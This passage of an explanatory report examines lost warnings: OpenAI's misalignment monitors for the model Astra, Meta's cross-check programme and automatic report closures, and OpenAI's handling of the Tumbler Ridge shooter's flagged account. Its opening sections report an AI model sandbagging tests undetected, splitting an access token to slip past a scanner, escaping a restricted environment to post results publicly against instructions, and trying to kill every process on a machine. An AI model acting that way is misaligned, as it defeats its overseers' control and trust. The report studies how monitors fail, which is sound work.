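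Testing a monitor on known misbehaviour can reveal weaknesses that employee reports do not. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in tests of its abilities, known as sandbagging, and ran the first layer of its production monitor on the results. OpenAI designed this layer to have higher recall than the next one, but it caught almost none of the sandbagging on multiple-choice questions and less than half on coding tasks. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the layer caught only 2.1% of the sandbagging on coding tasks.

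The first layer raises no alert for these events, so later layers cannot catch them if they receive only what it flags. An employee would also have trouble noticing this behaviour, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake.

### Scoring actions and scoring sessions

Many safety controls check one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this was not enough for an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to its assigned problem when a scanner blocked its command for containing an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had the program join them later, so the whole token never reached the scanner.

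Each step could look acceptable when checked on its own. Someone reading the session from the beginning would have seen that the scanner had already refused the action, and that the model had openly written in its explanation that it was trying to get around the scanner.

Combining scores for single actions does not solve this problem. If a monitor gives each of 200 steps a score of 0.05, both the average and the highest score are 0.05. If the scores are treated as independent probabilities, the chance that at least one step is harmful is nearly 100%, but a harmless session with the same length and scores would get the same result. The monitor has to evaluate the steps together, because the evidence is in how they relate.

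Reading a whole session can also reveal a problem too late. In another case, OpenAI told the model to post its results from a public programming benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions asked participants to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, and then made a public submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

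OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the session as it develops. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alert is false. This gives the final decision to the user, who may be no more careful than the testers in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. The test was not an exact replay because the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

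One of those misses shows how much the severity rating matters. After its commands stopped responding, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on the machine. The command timed out before it ran, so "low severity" fairly describes the result, but if it had run, it could have destroyed other work in progress. A security team would want to know about the attempt even though it failed.

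OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards strict and was adjusting them to interrupt users less often. Each adjustment could also remove some correct warnings, as exclusions in security rules can, so the original test results may not apply to later versions.

### Alerts for outside developers

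OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to customers when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring of all external use in which the model operates tools. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), people using ChatGPT or the coding product Codex may be asked to review a paused task before it continues. In other companies' products built on OpenAI's API, the task stops instead.

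The protection depends on how the developer's software sends those requests. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, distinguishes three cases:

| Type of request | Monitored | Can send alerts | Can stop the agent automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with a way to link requests into a conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, without such a link | Yes | Yes | No |
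| Chat Completions API | No | No | No |

Some software sends each request separately, without an identifier linking it to earlier ones. The monitor can still evaluate the request, but it cannot assemble the complete session or block the next step. OpenAI excludes the Chat Completions API because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time through that API.

To receive alerts, a developer has to set up a webhook for each project. A webhook is an address to which OpenAI's system automatically sends a message. If a developer uses unlinked requests and has not set up a webhook, the monitor can flag an agent's action without stopping the agent or notifying the developer.

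The message contains only an identification number. The developer's software has to use this number to retrieve the alert, which gives a general category of concern and the numbers of the affected request and response. The alert may also give a reason, but this only briefly describes the category and can be blank, for example when a customer has arranged for OpenAI not to retain its data. Someone then has to find the agent's work in the developer's records and decide whether the agent did anything wrong.

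An alert can also include a "request_paused" field. A value of "true" means that OpenAI's system has registered a block on the conversation. OpenAI warns that this does not confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before the monitor has assessed it.

Suppose an agent deletes a customer database and the monitor flags the deletion 40 seconds later. The alert may correctly show "request_paused: true" even though the database is already gone. The developer's software may also still be running commands that the agent sent before the block. OpenAI therefore tells developers to stop sending further actions themselves, avoid retrying the task automatically, and check what has already changed.

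The software receives the same error when an alert's ID is wrong, the account lacks access, or the record is missing or incomplete. OpenAI also states that the alerts are not a complete audit history, so a company that later wants to know which warnings it received and how its staff responded has to keep its own record.

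## Meta's exemptions, automatic closures and higher thresholds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, both flags posts that seem to break its rules and decides whether to remove them, whereas a developer who receives an OpenAI alert has to decide what to do about it. Meta has set aside many of its own flags, and many reports from users, for reasons ranging from protecting free speech to a shortage of moderators.

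Much of the public evidence comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its general recommendations. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, reports that Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules. Even with 99% accuracy, it would have made a million mistakes a day.

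### Cross-check

Meta normally removes an ordinary user's post or puts a warning screen over it when its software or a moderator flags the post as a violation. Under a programme called cross-check, Meta kept lists of users whose flagged posts stayed up until further reviewers had looked at them. The Wall Street Journal revealed details of the programme in September 2021, using documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes one of these documents, a 2019 internal review that called the favouritism "not publicly defensible". Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice.

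A listed user's flagged post went first to a regional team that knew the language. If that team confirmed the violation, the post went to the Early Response Team, which could apply exceptions that most moderators could not, such as one for newsworthy posts. This team could remove the post or consult specialists in policy, law and communications, and occasionally senior executives. A post could go through five reviews, including the original flag. Any later reviewer could end the process by finding no violation, but nobody below the Early Response Team could remove the post.

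Under this rule, each added review lets more violating posts stay up. Suppose each later reviewer independently clears one violating post in ten by mistake. After two reviews, 81% of the violating posts would still be due for removal, and after four reviews, 66%. Added reviews also protect harmless posts. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed one false flag in ten, only 1% of the flagged harmless posts would come down after two reviews.

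The reviews also took more than five days on average, with averages of about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta said that the posts with the longest waits were in its less severe categories, but it also told the Board that most views happen while a post is new. Removing a correctly flagged post after five days therefore prevents few of its views.

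Severe violations could also wait for review. The Board cites press reports that the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that the video stayed up for more than a day and drew 56 million views. Meta blamed a backlog. The Board found it hard to understand why a post like this, from an account with over 100 million followers, had not gone to the front of the queue.

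Meta defended cross-check by citing its overturn rate, the share of flags that later reviewers rejected. For listed users, this rate ranged from 30% to 90% over about a year. At 90%, the programme mostly saved harmless posts from removal, while at 30% it mostly kept violating posts online for longer. The rate doesn't show whether the reviewers were right, and Meta gave the Board no evidence that cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

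### Who benefited

Meta told the Board that cross-check protected people such as journalists in war zones and members of minorities who repost abuse to condemn it. However, Meta had no systematic way of finding the journalists and human rights defenders who should be on the lists. The lists also covered governments, celebrities, advertisers and other business partners. Meta chose users partly by how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made a mistake. It acknowledged that, in this programme, it preferred leaving up violating posts to removing harmless ones, partly "due to the perception of censorship". The Board concluded that the programme served business interests more directly than human rights.

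The Board could not check this against the lists because Meta declined to share them, citing users' privacy. Meta instead provided limited data about each account. For a quarter of the Instagram accounts, the data neither listed a country nor identified the user as a public figure or business partner.

In 2021 Meta began adding a form of cross-check for users who weren't on its lists. Software ranked flagged posts by factors such as their likely audience and the probability that the flag was wrong, and the highest-ranked posts waited for another review. But the regional teams had to review listed users' posts first. If nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision. Reviewers rejected 70% to 80% of the flags they examined in this queue, so Meta was probably removing many harmless posts because its reviewers had run out of time.

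Meta also had outright exemptions, which it called technical corrections. Each one blocked enforcement against one account for one type of violation, much as an exclusion stops a detection rule from alerting on a particular program. Meta applied about a thousand a day. Some had an ordinary justification, such as a reputable publisher posting so often that the spam detector kept flagging it. But teams had been able to add exemptions without coordinating, and Meta admitted that together these had unintentionally shielded some accounts from many kinds of enforcement.

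### What Meta changed

Meta agreed to carry out 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part. It rejected five and said it would study the feasibility of the remaining one. It promised to eliminate the backlog for listed users, set time limits for reviews, and stop technical corrections from covering the most severe violations. It also said it already removed some "extremely high severity" posts before the extra review, which qualifies the Board's finding that cross-checked posts stayed fully visible.

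Meta refused to mark protected accounts publicly, arguing that this would attract people who wanted to attack or exploit them. For the same reason, it would not tell users who reported such an account that the review might take longer.

A later Oversight Board document reports that Meta cleared the backlog and cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half. The extra review for listed users continued, and in April 2024 Meta renamed it Secondary Sensitive Entity Review. Clearing a backlog shortens the wait, but people can still see a violating post while it goes through the remaining reviews.

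### Reports that Meta closed without review

Cross-check delayed action on posts that Meta had already judged to be violations. Automatic closure can stop a warning before Meta has judged the post at all. If no moderator reaches a user's report in time, the system closes the report and the post stays up.

The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) follows one Instagram post through this process. In September 2020 a user with about 10,000 followers posted a cartoon character presenting "fun facts" that questioned the number of Holocaust victims and the existence of crematoria at Auschwitz. Five weeks later, Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial. Users reported the post six times in all.

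| Handling | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Software found no violation or closed the report | 3 reports | 1 report |
| A moderator found no violation | 1 report | 1 report |
| System closed an appeal without review | None | 1 appeal |

Meta said its rules would not have required it to remove the post before the ban, so only the last two reports and the appeal count as lost warnings. The moderator who examined the post in May 2023 made a clear error. The user who had reported it appealed, but the system closed the appeal under a policy Meta had introduced in 2020, when the pandemic left it short of moderators. Meta removed the post only after the Board took up the case.

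The Board objected that an emergency measure was still in force more than three years later. Meta replied in *Holocaust Denial Post* that it had since changed how the automation worked and kept only the internal "COVID-19" label, because changing it would have been technically difficult. Meta said it no longer used automation to make up for the pandemic shortage. It did not say that it had stopped closing appeals automatically, and users whose appeals the technology decides now get a message describing this as a standard decision.

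The Board found similar closures in other cases. In February 2023 a user reported a Facebook post three times for mocking a Syrian activist's injuries from a beating. According to the Oversight Board's *Image of gender-based violence* (2023), the system closed the reports because no moderator had reviewed them within 48 hours. Meta ranks reports by the severity of the suspected violation and how widely the post is spreading, among other signals. The Holocaust post had fewer than 500 views. The ranking is a reasonable way to use limited staff, but it works against victims whose abuser has a small audience.

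Meta's system closed a user's report of an AI-generated nude image resembling an Indian public figure under the same 48-hour limit, then closed the user's appeal. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) compares this case with one involving a similar image of an American public figure, which Meta's software removed automatically because it matched an image Meta had already banned. The system also automatically closed an appeal from the person who posted the American image. Automatic closure leaves the existing decision in place, so it can prolong a wrongful removal as well as leave a harmful post up.

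In September 2025 Meta's software flagged an apparently AI-generated sexualized video of a woman who was not a public figure, but Meta did not prioritize it for human review. The Oversight Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* reports that two users then complained and one appealed, and that nobody reviewed the appeal. An earlier review might not have led Meta to remove the video, because when its specialists finally examined it, they restricted it to adults but left it up. They had no sign that the woman was a real person who had not consented. The Board disagreed with the decision and ordered Meta to remove the video.

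These cases cannot show how often automatic closure loses a valid report, because the Board chose them from appeals by users who persisted. In 2024 the Board said it lacked enough information about the practice in general, but thought the possible harm was serious enough that Meta should assess the risk.

### Meta's case for higher thresholds

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's automatic filters would need much higher confidence before removing a post. The filters would also focus on illegal and severe violations rather than every kind. For the rest, Meta would generally wait for a user to report the post. Zuckerberg described this as a trade-off and said "we're going to catch less bad stuff", as quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*.

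Meta argues that wrongful removals also do harm. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024, when the company was removing millions of items a day, one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Even one million removals a day would have meant 100,000 to 200,000 wrongful ones. In some of the Board's cases, Meta had wrongly removed posts about breast cancer symptoms, an Indigenous artist's work and a news report that mentioned the Taliban. EFF, a digital rights organisation, welcomed Meta's admission that automation had caused such mistakes, but hoped the looser restrictions would apply to more than contentious American politics.

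A false alert in a security operations centre mainly wastes an analyst's time, whereas a wrongful removal silences someone who has done nothing wrong. Under the formula that Chowdhury and Tanvir use for security alerts, if a wrongful removal is as bad as leaving up a violating post, Meta should remove a post when the probability of a violation is at least 50%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80%. A high threshold can therefore be right for mild insults and wrong for threats of violence, which is roughly the distinction Meta drew.

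The weak point is that Meta relies on users to report less severe violations. If it still closes low-priority reports unread, both the filters and the moderators may miss a mildly abusive post with a small audience.

Meta raised its thresholds, switched off some error-prone systems and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. It said that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75%.

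Social Media Today objected that a company that enforces its rules less will inevitably make fewer mistakes. The objection is reasonable, because some kinds of removal fell by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If a company's removals fall from 1,000 to 500 and its mistaken removals fall from 150 to 75, 15% of its removals are still mistakes.

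Meta later published a figure that avoids this problem. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the worldwide precision of removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% and 92% respectively, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures suggest that precision has improved since December 2024, when it was estimated at 80% to 90%, though Meta may have measured it differently then. Precision does not account for the violating posts that Meta leaves up.

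### How prevalence sampling works

To estimate what it leaves up, Meta uses prevalence:

prevalence = views of violating content / all views of content

Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that Meta samples content views and has the content labelled to estimate how much of it breaks the rules. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view, so the result reflects what people see.

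The sample includes posts whether or not anyone flagged them, so it can reveal losses that counts of alerts miss. Meta lists four reasons a violating post may be in it: Meta detected the post only after people had seen it, people saw it while it waited for review, Meta reviewed it and wrongly left it up, or nobody detected or reported it. The delays and wrong decisions are suppression, and both raise prevalence.

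The proactive rate, another common measure, is the share of the posts Meta acted on that it found before any user reported them, so it does not reveal such losses. If Meta acts on 100 posts and found 97 of them itself, the rate is 97% whether another ten violating posts remain or another 10,000. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) makes the same point about its rate of over 97% for hate speech. The number of removals is also ambiguous. Removals under one of Meta's rules on dangerous organisations fell in early 2025 because of a software bug, but fewer violations could have caused the same drop.

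Violations are rare, so a reliable estimate needs a large sample. If the true prevalence is 0.07%, a random sample of 100,000 views will contain about 70 violating ones, but chance could easily make the number anything from 54 to 86. Distinguishing a prevalence of 0.07% in one period from 0.08% in another takes more than half a million views from each. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) proposes using machine learning to make the sampling more efficient and a language model to label the results. Likely violations can be sampled more often without biasing the estimate, provided that each item is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so that an item ten times as likely to be chosen counts one tenth as much.

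Prevalence is also limited as a test for suppression because it covers the whole platform and combines suppressed warnings with violations that nobody noticed. The Board asked Meta to publish how many views posts received during cross-check before Meta removed them. Meta declined and pointed to its published prevalence figures, which cannot show how much of the total came from cross-check. Counting by views also gives almost no weight to a post that badly harms one person but reaches only a few hundred others.

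The figure also depends on Meta's current rules. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta loosened its hate speech rules at about the same time as it raised its thresholds. If the new rules allow a post that the old ones banned, it no longer counts as a violation, even if as many people see it as before.

### Prevalence before and after January 2025

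Meta reported little change in prevalence for most types of violation after it raised its thresholds. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in the first quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the rise to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content on Facebook increased much more over the following year and a half.

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
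|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Not applicable |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The reported share roughly tripled, but the higher thresholds cannot explain the whole increase. If reviewers began labelling more of the same content as violent in the third quarter of 2025, the earlier figures were too low by the new standard, and nobody can compare the two periods directly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also announced that AI would help measure prevalence, a change that would affect later reports.

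The second quarter of 2025 provides the clearest evidence that looser enforcement did harm, because Meta itself attributed the increase to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Even that quarter's figures don't separate correct flags that fell below a higher threshold from violations that went undetected because Meta had switched a system off. The fall of about a fifth at the end of 2025 also suggests that enforcement affects the figures, because Meta credited it to better-tuned detection. Critics were therefore right that looser enforcement let more violent content through, but the data do not show a general surge in violations.

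The effect in the United States may have been larger than these figures suggest. Meta reported the early reduction in mistakes for that country alone, while the prevalence figures cover Facebook as a whole. If the changes mainly affected American posts, stable enforcement elsewhere would have diluted any increase in the overall figures.

Better detectors can ease the trade-off. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, a drop Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. Precision was still about 91% then. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

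Meta also uses language models to remove posts from the review queue when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rules. This gives moderators more time for other cases, but if a model wrongly clears a post, the review ends, as it does when a model wrongly closes a security alert. Prevalence sampling could reveal such mistakes if people labelled the sample independently. A similar model might miss the same violations, which would make the measured prevalence too low.

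## The flagged ChatGPT account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

When OpenAI's reviewers read a flagged conversation, they sometimes have to decide whether to tell the police about the user. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence, but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, the same user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, Canada.

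The 18-year-old killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The attack also injured about 25 people. On 21 February, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the earlier ban of her ChatGPT account, and Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting a few days later.

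### One alert, two decisions

OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's minister of artificial intelligence in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026).

| | Ban the account | Refer the user to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the user break OpenAI's usage policy? | Is there a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others? |
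| Who can then act | OpenAI | Police |
| Cost of acting wrongly | A harmless user loses an account | Police investigate a harmless person |
| Decision in June 2025 | Yes | No |

The threshold for contacting the police is higher than the threshold for a ban because a mistaken police visit harms the user more and cannot be reversed on appeal the way a ban can.

OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to alert the police. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some saw the messages as signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers declined. Mother Jones (2026) gives a similar account. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that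 families of the victims allege two employees who reviewed the account considered the user a credible threat.

The alert therefore got through every stage where the warnings in the earlier cases were lost. No filter dropped it, and reviewers took it seriously enough to argue about it. However, OpenAI told the police nothing until after the attack. The company could close an account, but only the police could visit the user or check for weapons.

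### What "credible and imminent" leaves out

OpenAI has described its 2025 referral threshold in two ways. A spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, while O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Planning is a narrower test, because someone who describes shootings for several days without naming a place or date may be dangerous without showing any plan. Such details seem to have mattered a lot under the old rules, since the new criteria, by O'Leary's account, allow for users who never mention a target, means or timing.

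The requirement that a threat be "imminent" matters even more, because it leaves out threats that develop slowly. The attack came eight months after the flag, so the reviewers may have been right in June that nothing was about to happen. Such a rule can be reasonable if somebody keeps watching and can reconsider when the danger grows, but OpenAI had closed the account it was watching.

### What the ban did to later visibility

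Banning an account stops a person from using it and ends the company's record of what they write there. The user opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising people who return after a ban, but O'Leary says the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then shared the account with the police.

*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the user was active on the second account until the day of the attack and that OpenAI has not said whether its systems ever flagged that account. The systems may have missed it. If they did flag it, a reviewer who did not know about the first account may have treated an escalating case as a first offence. That would resemble the error Uber's software made when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object.

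If OpenAI had left the first account open, the user could have gone on misusing it. But the company could have both banned the account and referred the case, or banned the account and arranged for someone to reconsider the case if the user returned. The second option depended on recognising the user, which OpenAI failed to do.

### What OpenAI changed

According to O'Leary's letter, mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and the referral criteria are more flexible. OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct point of contact, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account under the new rules.

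OpenAI seems to have begun loosening its criteria before the shooting, because O'Leary's letter, written 16 days after it, dates the work with experts to "several months ago". O'Leary does not mention applying the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. Such a review might have found this account in time to tell the police. An organisation that decides its threshold was too high has reason to review the cases it closed under the old one, starting with those its staff disagreed about.

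In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

Days later, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) set out the current process. Trained staff read each flagged account or conversation in context, including earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, ban the user or pass the case on. A smaller group of cases then gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. The risk must still meet both conditions, but reviewers can infer it without a stated plan.

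OpenAI has also added responses between a ban and a call to the police. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. A parent may know whether the teenager is writing a story or has access to a gun. Under further measures announced in October, ChatGPT can end a conversation that shows a fixation on violence, and OpenAI can pause the account if this happens repeatedly (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). However, ending a conversation does not alert anyone outside the company.

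### What happens after a referral

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or slightly more than two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not said how many accounts it considered, which countries' police received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without this information, the total can't show whether OpenAI's threshold for referring accounts is now set correctly.

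OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It cited two news reports, one of them about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. If the 54 days were continuous, his detention began around 20 June, so this referral was not one of the 200.

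IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage, says that OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he described to ChatGPT plans to kill his former girlfriend. Federal agents passed two months of messages to the county sheriff's office in May. Officers visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of his threats and harassment, and arrested him. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges under an agreement that gave him eight years' probation and spared him prison and a felony conviction on his record.

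In Florida, the police could check the chat record against the woman's evidence, which made the referral much more useful than the messages alone. But in both cases, investigators received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian lawyer rightly objects to this omission, because the replies can show whether the user was answering a question, continuing a story or raising the subject unprompted.

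Both warnings also went through another agency before reaching the police who acted on them. Someone can delay or drop an alert at each handover. A direct contact in Canada removes one handover, but OpenAI's count of referrals includes any that police received and never investigated.

### The case for referring more

The main argument for a lower threshold is that a missed attack does far more harm than a needless inquiry. The formula that Chowdhury and Tanvir use for security alerts can express this, with one addition. A referral helps only if the police can prevent the attack. Let F be the harm done by a needless referral, M the harm done by an attack, and s the chance that a referral would prevent it. Referring is then better on average when the probability of an attack is above

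F / (F + s × M)

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless referral. If the police would always prevent the attack, OpenAI should refer any user with more than about a 0.1% chance of attacking. If the police would prevent only one attack in ten, the threshold rises to about 1%. Few people would call a 1% chance "credible and imminent", so a rule with that standard could exclude many cases worth referring.

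The police may also hold information that a company lacks. According to The Decoder, the Tumbler Ridge shooter had allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox and joined online discussions of gun enthusiasts' videos. Each company saw only the activity on its own platform. Canale's security system raised an alert when several weak signals about one person added up, but the police can combine reports like this only if companies send them.

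Reviewers at an AI company are also poorly placed to judge whether a threat is credible, because they cannot interview the user, speak to relatives or find out who owns a gun. If they must establish credibility before making a referral, they have to do part of an investigation that only the police can carry out.

### The case against

The calculation depends heavily on F, the harm from a needless referral, which can be serious. Armed police may come to the home of someone who wrote violent fiction or described an unwanted thought. If the Brazilian farmer is innocent, OpenAI's referral led to an innocent man spending 54 days in custody. If a needless referral does a tenth as much harm as an attack and the police would prevent one attack in ten, the threshold rises to 50%.

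Referrals also affect users OpenAI never reports. People who expect a company to report their darkest thoughts may stop writing about them, including those whom a chatbot might have persuaded to seek help. Others may move to a service that nobody monitors. Setting the referral threshold too low could therefore reduce the number of warnings OpenAI sees.

The number of reports also affects s. Attacks are so rare, even among users who write about violence, that most additional referrals would concern people who were never going to hurt anyone. If OpenAI sends the police more reports than they can investigate, and the police cannot tell which are serious, they may reach fewer attackers than they would with a shorter list, just as reviewers find fewer true alerts in an unfiltered queue.

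Reports of child sexual abuse material show how large such a flow can become. OpenAI sends them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that reviews them and forwards them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, which is roughly 300 times the rate of the company's referrals in the third quarter.

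OpenAI says that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that its total includes supplements to earlier reports, so there are fewer cases than reports. Someone at NCMEC or in a police force then has to work out which reports belong together without merging separate cases, as with security alerts. A large volume can therefore burden investigators even when every report describes a real offence, and reports with little identifying information take longer to resolve. The published totals do not show how many reports investigators found useful.

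Threats of violence would be harder to process at that volume. An abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, but a violent conversation may be fiction, anger or a plan, and it may take an interview to tell which. Even with a tenth as many reports as there are for child safety, the police would have to assess about 70 such users a day. They would also need an organization like NCMEC to sort the reports, which would add a stage where a correct warning could be lost.

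However, OpenAI is a long way from that volume. Police in many countries could probably handle twice as many referrals if each included the full conversation and a clear reason for concern. The risk of overwhelming police is a strong argument against reporting every banned user, but only a weak argument against reporting the few whom trained reviewers want to refer. OpenAI could, for example, require managers to give a written reason when they overrule a reviewer's recommendation to contact police.

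Other AI companies face the same choice. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two cases in six weeks in which Anthropic reported conversations to the police, and notes that the company had published no threshold for either. If each company sets its own rule privately, the police cannot know how urgently to treat a referral. A report from a company that refers only the most serious 0.1% of its flagged users deserves a more urgent response than one from a company that refers 10% of them.

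### Judging the decision without the outcome

Whether OpenAI's reviewers decided well in June 2025 depends on what they could see then and on how many other accounts looked the same. The eight deaths the following February do not by themselves show that OpenAI should have called the police, because the reviewers did not know what would happen.

Suppose OpenAI banned 1,000 users that year for equally alarming messages and one of them went on to kill. To be sure of referring that user, it would have had to refer all 1,000. The other 999 would never appear in the news, so anyone looking back from the attack would see one obvious warning and none of the harmless accounts that resembled it. OpenAI has not published the number of similar bans.

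Some of the evidence is also easy to misuse. The messages on the second account cannot count against the June decision, because the user had not yet written them. O'Leary's statement that the new rules would lead to a referral came after the attack, when everyone involved knew whose account it was. Reviewers who read the account among a hundred similar ones, without knowing the outcome, might decide differently.

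Employees who read the messages at the time wanted to alert the police, and OpenAI seems to have started revising its criteria before the shooting. These facts are more informative than judgments made in hindsight because they do not depend on the outcome. They suggest that the 2025 threshold was too strict, although the employees' view would count for less if they had urged referrals in many cases that came to nothing.

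British Columbia's lawsuit asserts that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". A referral might have done so, but police visiting in June would have needed grounds to act, and their actions would have had to make a difference eight months later.

### Lawsuits and inquiries

The court cases may reveal more about what the reviewers saw. Seven families had already sued OpenAI in California when staff and students filed 30 more cases in September 2026. Premier Eby blamed the new cases on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia's government sued later that month. It alleges that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). By November there were 41 lawsuits, including one from the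 school district.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The families replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the cases, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots.

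One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist. California requires therapists to protect people their patients threaten, and he argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. The comparison is also weaker in practice because therapists know their patients and have relatively few of them, while OpenAI's reviewers see excerpts from strangers among hundreds of millions of users. But it fits this case better than most other cases, because people at OpenAI had read the messages and discussed the danger.

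A legal duty to report threats to the police would change companies' incentives in later cases. At present a company risks lawsuits after an attack if it refers too few users, but the harm from referring too many falls mostly on users and the police. If courts punished companies only for failing to report users who later carried out attacks, companies would have reason to report almost everything, including cases their reviewers considered harmless. Limiting the duty to threats that trained reviewers judged credible would prevent some of this overreporting, but it could also discourage companies from recording such judgments, or from reviewing conversations at all.

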